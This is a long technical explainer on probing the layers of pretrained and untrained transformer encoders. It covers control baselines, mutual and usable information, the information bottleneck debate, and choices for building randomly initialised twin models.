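# Comparing the information in each layer of pretrained and untrained transformer encoders

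## What is compared, and why a layer's score needs a control

A transformer encoder is a neural network that takes in a whole sequence at once, typically a sentence cut into word pieces, and turns it into one vector per piece, recomputed at every layer. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the best-known example. The vectors come without labels, so researchers usually study a layer with a probe, a small model trained to predict some property of the words from that layer's vectors alone. The encoder stays frozen while the probe is trained. If the probe does well on new sentences, the layer contains some information about the property.

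It is hard to decide what score counts as good. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained a linear probe to give each word of English newspaper text one of 45 part-of-speech tags (singular noun, plural noun, adjective and so on). The probe's input was vectors from ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT and built from recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word. The probe got 97.2% of the tags right from ELMo's first layer, 96.6% from its second, and 96.3% from an untrained recurrent network.

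The result is less striking because the untrained network still received ELMo's trained word vectors as input, so only the part that mixes a word with its context was random. Even so, a reader who saw only the 96.6% would probably conclude that the second layer had learned grammar from context, and a difference of 0.3 points is weak evidence for that. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) had already found trained recurrent networks only a few percentage points ahead of untrained ones, so the small gap is not limited to one model.

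Probes on transformers often score high too. In *What does BERT learn about prosody?* (2023), a probe on a weighted mix of frozen BERT layers tagged parts of speech with 96.0% to 98.5% accuracy on three datasets. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) found in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* that linear probes on frozen networks were competitive with purpose-built systems on many of their seventeen tasks. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low, and what to compare it with.

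### What the encoder computes

BERT's layers all share one design, which Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) describe in their survey *A Primer in BERTology*. Before the first layer, a tokeniser splits the text into tokens, keeping common words whole and breaking rarer ones into pieces. The network looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a table, then adds one vector for the token's position and another for the input segment it belongs to. The result is layer 0. At this stage, "run" has the same embedding in "a long run" as in "they run home", and neighbouring words have not affected its vector.

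Every later layer has two parts, or sublayers. In the attention sublayer, several attention heads work side by side. A head computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. It compares the query at position i with the keys at all positions, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values:

output_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j, where a_ij = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d)

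Here d is the number of entries in a key vector. Only attention moves information between positions. The feed-forward sublayer, a small network, then processes each position separately.

A residual connection around each sublayer adds the sublayer's input back to its output, and layer normalisation rescales the sum to a standard mean and spread. For a layer that receives the vectors h, the whole computation is:

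u = LayerNorm(h + Attention(h))

h′ = LayerNorm(u + FeedForward(u))

Because of the residual connections, part of the original token vector travels up through the stack whatever the weights happen to be.

Those weights start out as random numbers. Pretraining adjusts them and the embedding table by hiding randomly chosen tokens in a large body of text and training the network to predict them from the rest. BERT was also trained to predict whether two sentences were adjacent in the original text. Neither task uses grammatical labels, so it is interesting when a layer separates nouns from verbs. The pretrained encoder is the network after this training and before any fine-tuning for a particular task.

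A layer representation is the set of vectors that one layer outputs, one per position. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) labels these representations H(0) to H(L), where H(0) is the embeddings, and most later work does the same. However, a French speech study discussed below numbers the first transformer layer 0. The base version of BERT has twelve layers above the embeddings, and each vector contains 768 numbers.

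A linear probe multiplies such a vector by a matrix, adds a constant for each label and picks the label with the highest result. With 45 tags as labels and 768 numbers in the vector, the probe has about 35,000 weights, all learned from labelled sentences. A good score may therefore reflect what the layer holds or how much the probe learned from those sentences. Belinkov formally defines the score as a function of the probe, the labelled data, the network and any data the network was trained on.

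### Three conditions

The remedy is to run exactly the same measurement on two further objects, neither of which has learned anything.

One control is a random-tensor baseline, which replaces the layer representation with random numbers in the same shape. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026), a probing study of fiction, uses random vectors with the same number of dimensions and the same variance as BERT's, and trains the probe on them with unchanged settings. These vectors contain no information about the text, so the probe's score on them comes only from the measure and the sample size.

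For plain accuracy on a large test set, this run should score roughly the frequency of the most common label, since a probe with no useful input should do best by always predicting that label. The two can differ in other settings. For example, the fiction study gives rare classes extra weight in training, which pushes an uninformed probe away from the most common label. Some measures use no labels, so a label frequency can't replace the run for those measures.

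The other control is an untrained twin, a network with the pretrained encoder's architecture and random weights, which reads the same sentences. The gain in score from random tensors to the twin shows how much the input and the architecture contribute without learning. This gain can be large because random weights still map different words to different vectors, and a probe with enough labelled text can learn which tag goes with each vector. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) gives a similar explanation for decoder-only language models, in which no position has access to later ones. It attributes its untrained models' above-chance results to similarities between the input embeddings that survive the random projections.

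The training difference is the pretrained encoder's score minus its untrained twin's score at the same layer on the same data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this difference is the quantity of interest, because comparing a score with guessing does not separate what the model computed from what was already in its input.

The difference in score between a trained and an untrained encoder depends heavily on which weights are random. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, probed BERT for parts of speech with a small neural network and got 90.25%. With the layers reset to random values and the trained embeddings left in place, they got 86.53%. With the embeddings reset as well, they got 69.16%. The difference is 3.7 points or 21.1 points for the same encoder, task and probe. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language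 models* (2026) redraws only the weights inside the transformer blocks and keeps the trained input embedding and final normalisation.

Cao and colleagues' results on other tasks show that the near-tie is partly specific to parts of speech, which can mostly be determined from the word alone. On dependency parsing, where the probe must work out which word depends on which, the pretrained model scored 76.65 and the version with trained embeddings and random layers scored 54.09. On recognising names of people, places and organisations, they scored 84.80 and 69.35.

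### The accounting

Written out for one layer, the three conditions give a sum:

pretrained score = random-tensor score + (twin − random tensors) + (pretrained − twin)

The table's scores come from three sets of experiments. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) averages scores over 247 tasks in 42 languages, such as predicting the case of a noun or the tense of a verb. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tagged parts of speech with GPT-2, a decoder-only model. The third set is the feature search in *The Signs Were Always There*, on a scale where guessing scores 50. The lowest score in each row is a majority-class or chance rate, used in place of a score for random tensors.

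| Source and model | Lowest score | Untrained twin | Pretrained | Lowest to twin | Twin to pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Morphosyntactic probing*: multilingual BERT, all weights random | 41.0 | 67.0 | 90.4 | 26.0 | 23.4 |
| Same, trained embeddings kept | 41.0 | 73.5 | 90.4 | 32.5 | 16.9 |
| Li and colleagues: GPT-2, all weights random | 12.6 | 47.9 | 94.0 | 35.3 | 46.1 |
| *The Signs Were Always There*: Qwen 3.5-4B, random weights | 50.0 | 60.8 | 80.1 | 10.8 | 19.3 |

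GPT-2's untrained twin scores far below the pretrained model, in contrast to the ELMo result. The twin in the second row keeps the trained embeddings, so the 32.5 points in the "lowest to twin" column include some of the effects of training, and the 16.9 points cover only what training did to the layers above the embeddings.

The two BERT rows and the GPT-2 row come from probes on a mix of layers, so they cannot show at which layers the training difference arises. *What has LeBenchmark Learnt about French Syntax?* (2024) compares a pretrained 24-layer speech encoder with an untrained baseline at each layer. For parts of speech, the baseline scores about 24% at every layer. The pretrained encoder starts at 36.8%, climbs to 65.5% at layer 15 and drops steeply over the last three layers. The training difference grows from about 13 points to about 41, then shrinks. On a simplified parsing task,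 the pretrained encoder peaks at 52% and falls in the final layers to the level of the untrained baseline, which averages 35%. Without that baseline, a score of 35% in a top layer would look like evidence that the layer encodes a modest amount of syntax.

Another subtraction, the context gain, compares layers within a single network. It is the score at a given layer minus the score at layer 0, and it measures what the layers have added to the embeddings. In multilingual BERT, the embedding layer alone scores about 80% on the word-form tasks, roughly ten points below the mix of all layers, so most of the word-form information the probe can recover is present before any attention takes place.

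*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how much conclusions about BERT's layers depend on the baseline. It compared linear probes on each layer of the pretrained model with probes on 100 random re-initialisations. For part-of-speech tagging, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. For the sentiment of film reviews, no layer did, although every layer beat guessing by a wide margin. The other layers can still contain part-of-speech information, because much of it is already in the token embeddings and passes through random layers intact.

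### Why the parts are not causes

The sum always balances because it is only subtraction. It does not divide the pretrained score into portions due to the input, the architecture and training, because the twin's points need not be part of that score at all.

Hewitt and Liang also gave each word type a random tag and trained the probe on those tags, a control task that it can solve only by memorising words. The probe reached 75.7% on the random tags from the untrained network and 65.2% from ELMo's second layer. Word identity was therefore harder to read from the trained layer, yet real part-of-speech accuracy was slightly higher there. The probe reached almost the same part-of-speech accuracy from the two networks in different ways, so the training difference of 0.3 points badly understates how much training had changed. The ceiling also limits this difference, because the untrained twin already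 scores 96.3% and training can add less than four points.

How much each part contributes also depends on the other parts. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, trained embeddings added about 17 points to the score of a network with random layers, but they could add a different amount to trained layers. Putting trained layers on top of random embeddings would not measure that amount reliably, because training fitted the layers to their original embeddings, and a low score would mostly reflect the mismatch.

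### The order of work

The researcher has to choose the measure first, because the controls depend on it and because someone who chooses it after seeing the scores can pick a flattering one. The next step is to prepare two controls, which are random tensors in the shape that the measure takes as input and a twin of the encoder with a written record of which weights are random. The researcher then measures every layer under all three conditions, with the same sentences and probe settings. Measuring only one well-chosen layer would have missed the collapse at the top of the French speech encoder.

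The differences are worth testing only after that. The test needs several untrained twins, because a single twin, with one random draw of weights, may score unusually high or low. Interpretation comes last, and it starts from Belinkov's warning that the network may not use a property that a probe can read from a layer.

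## Choosing what "information" means before measuring it

A probe's accuracy depends on what the layer contains and on how much the probe can compute on its own. Mutual information, a stricter notion from information theory, ignores how hard the layer is to read. A random network usually loses none of its input by this measure, so mutual information hardly distinguishes it from a trained one. Finding out what training did requires a notion of information that takes this difficulty into account. Several long disputes about neural networks result from people using the word "information" for different quantities.

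### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy is the uncertainty about a variable. If a word's tag T takes the value t with probability p(t), its entropy in bits is:

H(T) = −Σ_t p(t) log₂ p(t)

A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and sixteen equally common tags have 4. The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who knows R. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

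I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

It is zero when R has no bearing on T, and it is the same in both directions.

In a hypothetical language with three words, "table" is always a noun and makes up a quarter of all text, "eat" is always a verb and makes up another quarter, and "love" makes up the remaining half, split equally between noun and verb. Nouns and verbs are then equally common, so H(T) is 1 bit. Seeing "table" or "eat" settles the tag, while seeing "love" leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so H(T | word) is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits. The word alone therefore gives 0.5 bits about its tag. If the neighbouring words always show whether "love" is a noun or a verb, the whole sentence gives 1 bit, and the other 0.5 bits come from context.

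### What a layer can gain

Processing cannot create mutual information. If B is computed from A alone, then B cannot tell anyone more about X than A does, a rule known as the data processing inequality. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, applied it to a stack of layers T₁, T₂ and so on, for an input X and a label Y:

H(X) ≥ I(X; T₁) ≥ I(X; T₂) ≥ …

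I(X; Y) ≥ I(T₁; Y) ≥ I(T₂; Y) ≥ …

A transformer encoder fits this pattern because each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. The residual connections copy that output forward and add nothing directly from earlier layers. The full set of vectors at any layer of BERT therefore can't contain more information about the sentence or its grammar than the full set at layer 0.

Probe scores still often rise with depth, as they did in the French speech encoder up to layer 15. This is partly because a probe usually reads one vector at a time. At layer 0, the vector for "love" depends on the word and its position but not on its neighbours, so in the three-word language it gives about 0.5 bits about the tag. Attention then mixes in the neighbouring vectors, so the vector for "love" can gain the full bit. The extra half-bit was already in the layer, at other positions. The inequality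 would apply to a single position only if each vector depended only on the one below it, as in a stack without attention.

The other reason is that some information is easier to extract than the rest, and mutual information doesn't reflect this.

### Why random layers lose so little

With fixed weights and dropout switched off, an encoder is a deterministic function. The input X determines the layer's output T, so I(X; T) equals H(T). If no two inputs produce the same output, H(T) also equals H(X), and the layer has lost no information about the input.

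Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, explain that in a randomly initialised network with invertible activation functions and unlimited precision, any two different inputs almost certainly produce different activations. For a dataset of N equally likely inputs, the mutual information between the input and any layer is then log₂ N bits. With 4,096 inputs, it is 12 bits at every layer, however well the network performs.

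For inputs from a continuous distribution, the mutual information between the input and a layer's output is usually infinite. Tanner and Ughi (2021), in *Mutual Information of Neural Network Initialisations*, got finite values for untrained feed-forward networks by adding random noise at each layer. Their lower bound on the mutual information then fell with depth and varied with the spread of the random weights. Applied to an untrained encoder, this method would give a value that partly reflects the initialisation scheme and the amount of noise the researcher chose.

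Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a similar result for transformers. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. For two different prompts s and s′, they consider the squared distance between the vectors r that the network gives at the last token, as a function of the weights θ:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

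The prompts collide when h(θ) is zero. Every component of the network is real-analytic, a particular kind of smooth function, so h is too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. h is not zero everywhere, because some choice of weights always separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ at the last token, the weights can pass that token's embedding through. If they differ earlier, one attention head can make the last position attend almost entirely to the first mismatch. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore make the prompts collide with probability zero.

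The proof for training follows the weights through each step of gradient descent. A step could create collisions only by collapsing the region of possible starting weights onto a set with zero volume. Each step is a real-analytic map, which can stretch or bend this region but almost never collapses it, so the probability of a collision is still zero after any finite number of steps.

Experiments support this. Nikolaou and colleagues ran 100,000 prompts through several pretrained models and compared about 5 billion pairs of last-token vectors. They found no collisions, counting any two vectors less than 0.000001 apart as a collision. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.620 apart at the last. They also took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, extended each with every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, and compared more than 343 billion pairs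 per model, again without a collision. One can still build a model that maps different inputs to the same vector, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

The theorem and the tests cover only decoder-only models, not BERT. Much of the argument looks likely to carry over, since BERT uses the same smooth components and its attention can also single out one position, but this is a guess based on the structure of the proof. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, assume that every BERT vector is unique because there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many possible vectors. This shows that every sentence could have its own vector, but a particular network could still give two sentences the same one. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) concludes more cautiously that counting does not rule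 injectivity out. The claim also concerns only the tokens the network receives, so two sentences that differ only at a masked word are the same input to BERT.

If the pretrained encoder and its untrained counterpart are both injective, their exact mutual information with the input is identical at every layer, whatever training changed. Their mutual information with any label is also identical, because an injective layer preserves all the information the sentence contains about the label. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby acknowledge the underlying problem, which is that randomly shuffling the input patterns of a deterministic function leaves the mutual information unchanged. Mutual information therefore can't distinguish an orderly arrangement from a disorderly one.

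### How bins make information disappear

Researchers have nevertheless published many graphs in which mutual information falls during training. They usually get finite, changing values by dividing each neuron's range into bins and recording only which bin contains the activation.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby did this for small feed-forward networks, with layers of at most 12 neurons and 4,096 possible inputs. The neurons used the tanh activation function, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, and the researchers divided that range into 30 equal bins. Early in training, the layers gained information about the label. Then, over a much longer phase, they lost information about the input. The researchers suggested that this compression is largely why deep networks avoid overfitting.

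Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, repeated the experiment with tanh and got the same result. The compression phase disappeared when they switched to ReLU, an activation function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and used 100 bins up to the largest activation seen in training.

They explained the difference with a single hidden neuron, which multiplies a random input x by a weight w and applies tanh. For small w, the activations lie close to zero and fill only a few bins. As w grows, they spread over more bins and the estimate rises. For very large w, nearly every activation is close to −1 or 1 and falls in one of the two outermost bins, so the estimate drops to about 1 bit. Because tanh is invertible, the exact activation still determines x, so the information is lost only in the binning, which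 is not part of the network.

According to Lorenzen and colleagues, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied on the conference's review forum that their critics did not know how to estimate mutual information, and gave an example of a ReLU network that did compress. Saxe and colleagues tried two other estimators and still saw no compression with ReLU. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which adapts the bins to the activations, found that individual ReLU networks sometimes, but not always, compress. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reviews further studies in which compression depended on the initial weights or on whether training penalised large weights.

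Lorenzen and colleagues removed the estimation problem by rounding the activations to a few levels while the network was running and training. Because the rounded values are the network's real states, its mutual information can be calculated exactly. Only the last hidden layer compressed with tanh and no hidden layer did with ReLU, while the output layer compressed with both. So binning does not fully explain the original finding, but the critics were right that compression is not general. Larger networks showed no compression even with coarse rounding, because they had so many possible states that no information was lost.

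All of these were small networks without attention, so the results are weak evidence about whether BERT compresses its input. The measurement problem applies to BERT too, because a binned estimate mostly measures how tightly the vectors cluster relative to the bin width. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) cites work that equates the drop in mutual information with this geometric clustering. If training only makes the vectors larger, fixed bins can show more information in the trained model than in its untrained twin.

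At BERT's width, bins have the opposite problem. A vector of 768 numbers with 30 bins each has 30⁷⁶⁸ possible cells, or about 3,770 bits, but only 22 bits are needed to give each vector in a sample of 5 million its own cell. Nearly every vector would probably get its own cell, and the estimate would be at its maximum for both networks.

### Clusters in place of bins

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, avoided this problem by clustering whole vectors. They took the vectors at a given layer for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent words and word pieces, sorted these vectors into 10,000 clusters, and replaced each vector with its cluster number. The mutual information between cluster and token cannot exceed about 10 bits, the entropy of 1,000 equally common tokens.

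They compared three training objectives, using the same architecture, the same training data and the same initial weights:

- A translation model's encoder, which reads an English sentence so that a decoder can translate it.
- A left-to-right language model, which predicts the next token from the earlier ones.
- A masked language model, trained as BERT is, with 15% of the tokens to predict.

In the language model, a token's vector gave less and less information about that token from the bottom layer to the top, which makes sense for a network that has to predict the next token. The translation encoder lost much less, presumably because the decoder needs to know which words it is translating. The masked model, given text with nothing masked, first lost information about the token and then recovered it in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues describe the network as first encoding the context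 and then reconstructing the token.

A second measurement supports this account. They replaced some of the masked model's input tokens with random ones, so that the token it received differed from the one it had to predict. Information about the received token fell with depth, while information about the correct token rose.

The true mutual information for a whole layer cannot fall and then recover, because that would violate the data processing inequality. A single vector can regain information, and Voita and colleagues infer that it comes from other tokens in the context. But the first experiment doesn't rule out that the token's identity stayed in the vector throughout, in directions that did not affect the clusters, and became prominent again near the top. Because a cluster number discards most of what is in a vector, the estimate would then fall and recover even if the vector neither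 lost nor regained information.

They also warn that mutual information is hard to estimate from a limited sample, and they check the two stages with a method that compares layers directly. All three models in these graphs are trained, so the differences between the curves show the effect of the training objective. Showing the effect of training itself would require applying the same clustering procedure to an untrained model with the same architecture.

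The method takes a lot of computation for wide networks. In *How does Architecture Influence the Base Capabilities of Pre-trained Language Models?*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used a clustering estimate on BERT and GPT models with 128 numbers per vector. For models with 768, they used a test that needs less computation, which predicts the output token as the one whose average vector is nearest.

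### Information that a probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the difficulty of reading into the definition. They start from a family V of allowed predictors, for example all linear probes. Each predictor f turns a vector r into a probability for every label, and its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct one. The uncertainty that remains for this family is the lowest average loss any member can reach:

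H_V(Y | R) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[r](y)]

H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity for predictors that see no input. Usable information is the difference:

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | R)

If V contains every possible function, this measure equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains fewer functions, processing the data can increase the usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. The plain text and the encrypted text have the same mutual information with the sender's plans, but a reader with limited computing power can use only the plain text, so decrypting the message creates usable information.

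The same thing happens with a vector of just two entries, a and b, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label Y is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Anyone who knows a and b knows Y, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But a linear probe can do no better than assign 50% to each label, because neither entry alone helps predict Y and no weighted sum of the two separates the cases. Its loss is 1 bit with or without the input, so the usable information is zero.

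A layer can then add a third entry, c = max(0, a + b − 1), which is 1 only when both a and b are 1. Since Y equals a + b − 2c, a linear probe can now bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero. Usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit, while mutual information stays at 1 bit.

The new entry does not have to come from training. Almost any unit of the form max(0, w₁a + w₂b + k) with random weights would work, provided it is zero for some of the four possible inputs and positive for others. Random layers can therefore add usable information, so a rise from layer 0 to a higher layer does not show that training caused it. The comparison with the untrained twin is as necessary for this measure as for accuracy.

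Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the error for N labelled examples, which holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ:

error ≤ 4 × (complexity of V) + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

B is the largest absolute log-probability that the predictors may give. The complexity term is larger for families that can fit random noise, and it usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. With 200,000 labelled words, B = 5 and δ = 0.05, the second term alone is about 0.08 bits. This is a worst-case bound and the typical error may be much smaller, but it is a reason for caution about differences of a few hundredths of a bit.

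*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also describes a conditional version, which measures how much information a predictor can use from a vector beyond what another variable provides. If that variable is the word itself, the measure shows what the vector adds to knowing the word.

### How strong the probe should be

A researcher who adopts usable information has to choose the family of probes, and people disagree about how. Pimentel and colleagues argue for the strongest probe available. Their target is mutual information, which nobody can compute directly, and any probe gives a lower bound on it:

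H(T) − (probe's average loss) = I(T; R) − (gap between the probe's predictions and the true probabilities)

The gap is never negative, so a better probe always gives a closer estimate. Hewitt and Liang asked whether a high score means that the representation encodes grammar or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues reply that there is no difference between the two in terms of information.

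They tested this on multilingual BERT in eleven languages, training 50 neural probes of various sizes for each estimate and keeping the best. As a control, they used fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. In English, part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits. The best probe on BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and the best probe on fastText left 0.39, a difference of 0.16 bits. For these tags, BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and in Turkish it did worse by 0.13 bits. For dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, BERT did better in all eleven, by at most 12% of the label entropy.

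If every BERT vector is unique, the Turkish result cannot be a true difference in mutual information, because each BERT vector identifies its word and so contains all the information in that word's fastText vector. The probes must have underestimated mutual information by more for BERT than for fastText. Even the best of 50 probes, trained on about 38,000 Turkish words, gave an estimate that partly reflected how hard it is to extract information from BERT's vectors.

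A more serious problem with the strongest-probe rule is that it can't distinguish BERT from an untrained twin if the twin is injective. With a perfect probe, both networks' vectors would give exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues accept this for BERT. They conclude that a perfect probe reveals facts about language but none about the representations, and they recommend that future work focus on how easy information is to extract.

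The case for simple probes is that if a linear probe can find nouns and verbs, the layer has arranged its vectors in a way that later computation could easily use. In BERT, the next attention sublayer begins by applying linear maps to these vectors, so linear probes are arguably a natural choice. Hewitt and Liang went further and preferred probes that do badly on random labels.

Pimentel and colleagues object that this penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. They also argue that the number of layers in a probe is a poor guide to its power, since a single hidden layer can represent any function if it is wide enough. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) takes a middle position and recommends choosing probes with a randomised control rather than by loss alone. It finds that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent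 for this purpose.

Hewitt and Liang found that ELMo's second layer did better than its word vectors at part-of-speech tagging when they used a linear probe, but not when they used a small neural probe. Pimentel and colleagues take this to mean that the second layer made the information more accessible without adding any, which seems right. A researcher who used only the neural probe would have missed this real effect of the layers, and one who used only the linear probe might have mistaken it for new information.

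The strongest-probe rule therefore defeats the purpose of comparing trained and untrained encoders. It is better to choose a probe family in advance and name it next to the result. Running both linear and small neural probes takes little extra work. If the difference between trained and untrained encoders is large with linear probes but small with neural ones, training has mostly made the property easier to read.

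### Matching the measure to the question

| Question | Measure | What to expect when comparing a pretrained encoder with its untrained twin |
|---|---|---|
| Do different inputs stay different? | Exact mutual information between input and layer, or a search for collisions | Almost certainly no difference in decoder-only models, and probably none in encoders |
| How closely do the vectors bunch together? | Mutual information after binning or clustering | A difference that depends on the scale of the vectors and the number of bins or clusters |
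| How much does a sentence reveal about a label? | Label entropy minus the loss of the strongest probe available | A difference that vanishes as the probe approaches perfection |
| How much about a label can a certain kind of probe recover from a layer? | Usable information, with the family named | A difference in either direction, which holds only for that family |
| What does the vector add to knowing the word? | Usable information conditional on the word | A difference with the word's own contribution removed |
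| How many bits do the labels cost, counting the probe? | Codelength | A difference that also reflects how hard the probe is to learn |
| How does a layer arrange its inputs, leaving labels aside? | CKA between layers, or matrix entropy within one | A difference in geometry, which need not affect any particular label |

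## Building the untrained twin

To build an untrained twin, a researcher must decide which weights to redraw, what distribution to draw them from and how large to make them. These decisions determine what the training difference measures, because it excludes the effect of anything the twin keeps from the pretrained encoder.

### Five ways to randomise an encoder

The most thorough option is to redraw every weight with the model's own initialiser, the routine that sets the weights before pretraining begins. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) describes one for decoder-only language models. It draws all weight matrices from a normal distribution with mean 0. The standard deviation is 0.02/√(2n) for the feed-forward weights, where n is the number of layers, and 0.02 for the rest. With twelve layers, the feed-forward weights are therefore about a fifth the size of the others.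 Layer normalisation multiplies each standardised number by a gain and adds a bias. The gains start at 1 and the biases at 0, so they have no effect at first. BERT's configuration also uses 0.02, but doesn't scale any weights by the number of layers. The difference between the pretrained encoder and this kind of twin reflects everything that pretraining changed, including the word vectors.

Another option is to keep the trained embeddings and redraw only the blocks, which are the attention and feed-forward layers above them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* made its 100 random versions of BERT this way. Its finding that no layer clearly beat them on film-review sentiment is therefore about the blocks, and BERT may still have learned a good deal about sentiment in its embedding table. (Researchers also re-randomise layers before fine-tuning, but that tests whether a later task needs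 the pretrained weights.)

A third kind of twin uses random orthonormal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaced all of ELMo's weights above the embedding layer with such matrices and kept the trained embeddings. None of these matrices stretches some directions more than others, so uneven stretching by the random weights can't explain why this twin scores lower than the trained network. But the entries of a 768 × 768 orthonormal matrix have a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036, which is nearly twice BERT's default. A researcher who wants to change only the shape of the distribution has to multiply the matrix by about 0.55.

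Shuffling the trained weights within each matrix keeps every value, including the extreme ones, but destroys their arrangement, so it tests whether the arrangement matters beyond the distribution of values. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) took a small convolutional image network from an early point in training, shuffled its weights within each layer, and trained it from there. The network did no better than when it started from its original random weights. Shuffling only among weights with the same sign hurt performance less, especially with weights from later in training. This suggests that the pattern of signs held some of what the network had learned, so a twin that preserves the signs is not fully untrained.

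The last option is the step-0 checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights from just before training. It differs from the pretrained model only by training. It is available only if the developers saved it, and it is a single random initialization. Because the pretrained weights started from that initialization, the two networks may be more similar in a direct comparison than the pretrained network would be to one with a new random initialization.

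In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared step 0 with a looser version of shuffling. They used Pythia, a family of decoder-only models with public checkpoints, and redrew each matrix from a normal distribution with the trained matrix's mean and variance. They then trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's vectors as combinations of a few learned directions, on each version. By their measures, the redrawn models resembled the trained one more closely than step 0 did, particularly among the larger models. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because training changes the overall size of the weights, which their redraw preserves. The difference between a trained model and its twin therefore includes that change if the twin comes from step 0, but not if its weight sizes are matched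 to the trained model's.

### Why the embeddings matter so much

Trained embeddings added 17 points in Cao and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that an embedding table can learn a lot about words by itself. The gain was smaller on the word-form tasks in *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models*, at 6.5 points for multilingual BERT and 4.6 for XLM-RoBERTa, another multilingual encoder. *No Training Required* (2019) tested sentence encoders with no trained layers, and its best ones scored between 0.9 and 9.3 points higher with pretrained word vectors than with random ones, depending on the task.

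A twin with trained embeddings mostly encodes information about single words. Shuffling the words around the target lowered pretrained multilingual BERT's accuracy from 90.4% to 84.6%, but such changes moved the random models' accuracy by less than 1%. *Morphosyntactic probing* concludes that random models rely mostly on word identity and therefore does not use them as baselines. That seems too strict, because a baseline that represents the words but ignores their order can help show what the trained layers do with context, as long as nobody mistakes its score for evidence of grammatical knowledge.

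The difference between a pretrained model and a twin that keeps its trained embeddings overstates what the trained layers add, because the twin's random layers make word information harder to read. Multilingual BERT's twin scores about 6.5 points lower than a probe on the same trained embeddings alone, so the trained layers account for only about ten points of the 16.9-point difference. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* found a similar loss when it passed trained embeddings through random transformer blocks and probed for spatial information. At the last layer, a linear probe could predict only about 38% of the variance.

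Researchers with the resources should build both twins. The fully random one shows the effect of all of pretraining, and the one with trained embeddings shows how trained and random blocks differ when they start from the same vectors. The second twin also helps check the code, because its layer 0 vectors should match the pretrained encoder's exactly, and any difference means there is an error in the set-up.

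### Initialisation scale and normalisation gains

A twin's behaviour can also depend heavily on the size of its random weights. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* tested this with 156 untrained runs based on eight decoder-only models. The researchers redrew the blocks in one of two ways:

- In family F, they drew the matrices from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and set the normalisation gains to 1 and the biases to 0. They varied σ from 0.005 to 0.2.
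- In family G, they drew every parameter in the blocks from that distribution, including the gains. They varied σ from 0.02 to 1.

They fed 96 long documents to each network and described the geometry of each document at each layer with two numbers:

u = |δ|² / √(tr C²)

d_C = (tr C)² / tr C²

Here δ is the difference between the document's average token vector and the average over the other 95 documents, C is the covariance matrix of the token vectors within the document, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The document distinguishability u is high when a document's tokens lie far from those of other documents, relative to how much they vary among themselves. The document dimension d_C is the effective number of directions in which the tokens vary. If they vary equally in 100 directions and in no others, d_C is 100.

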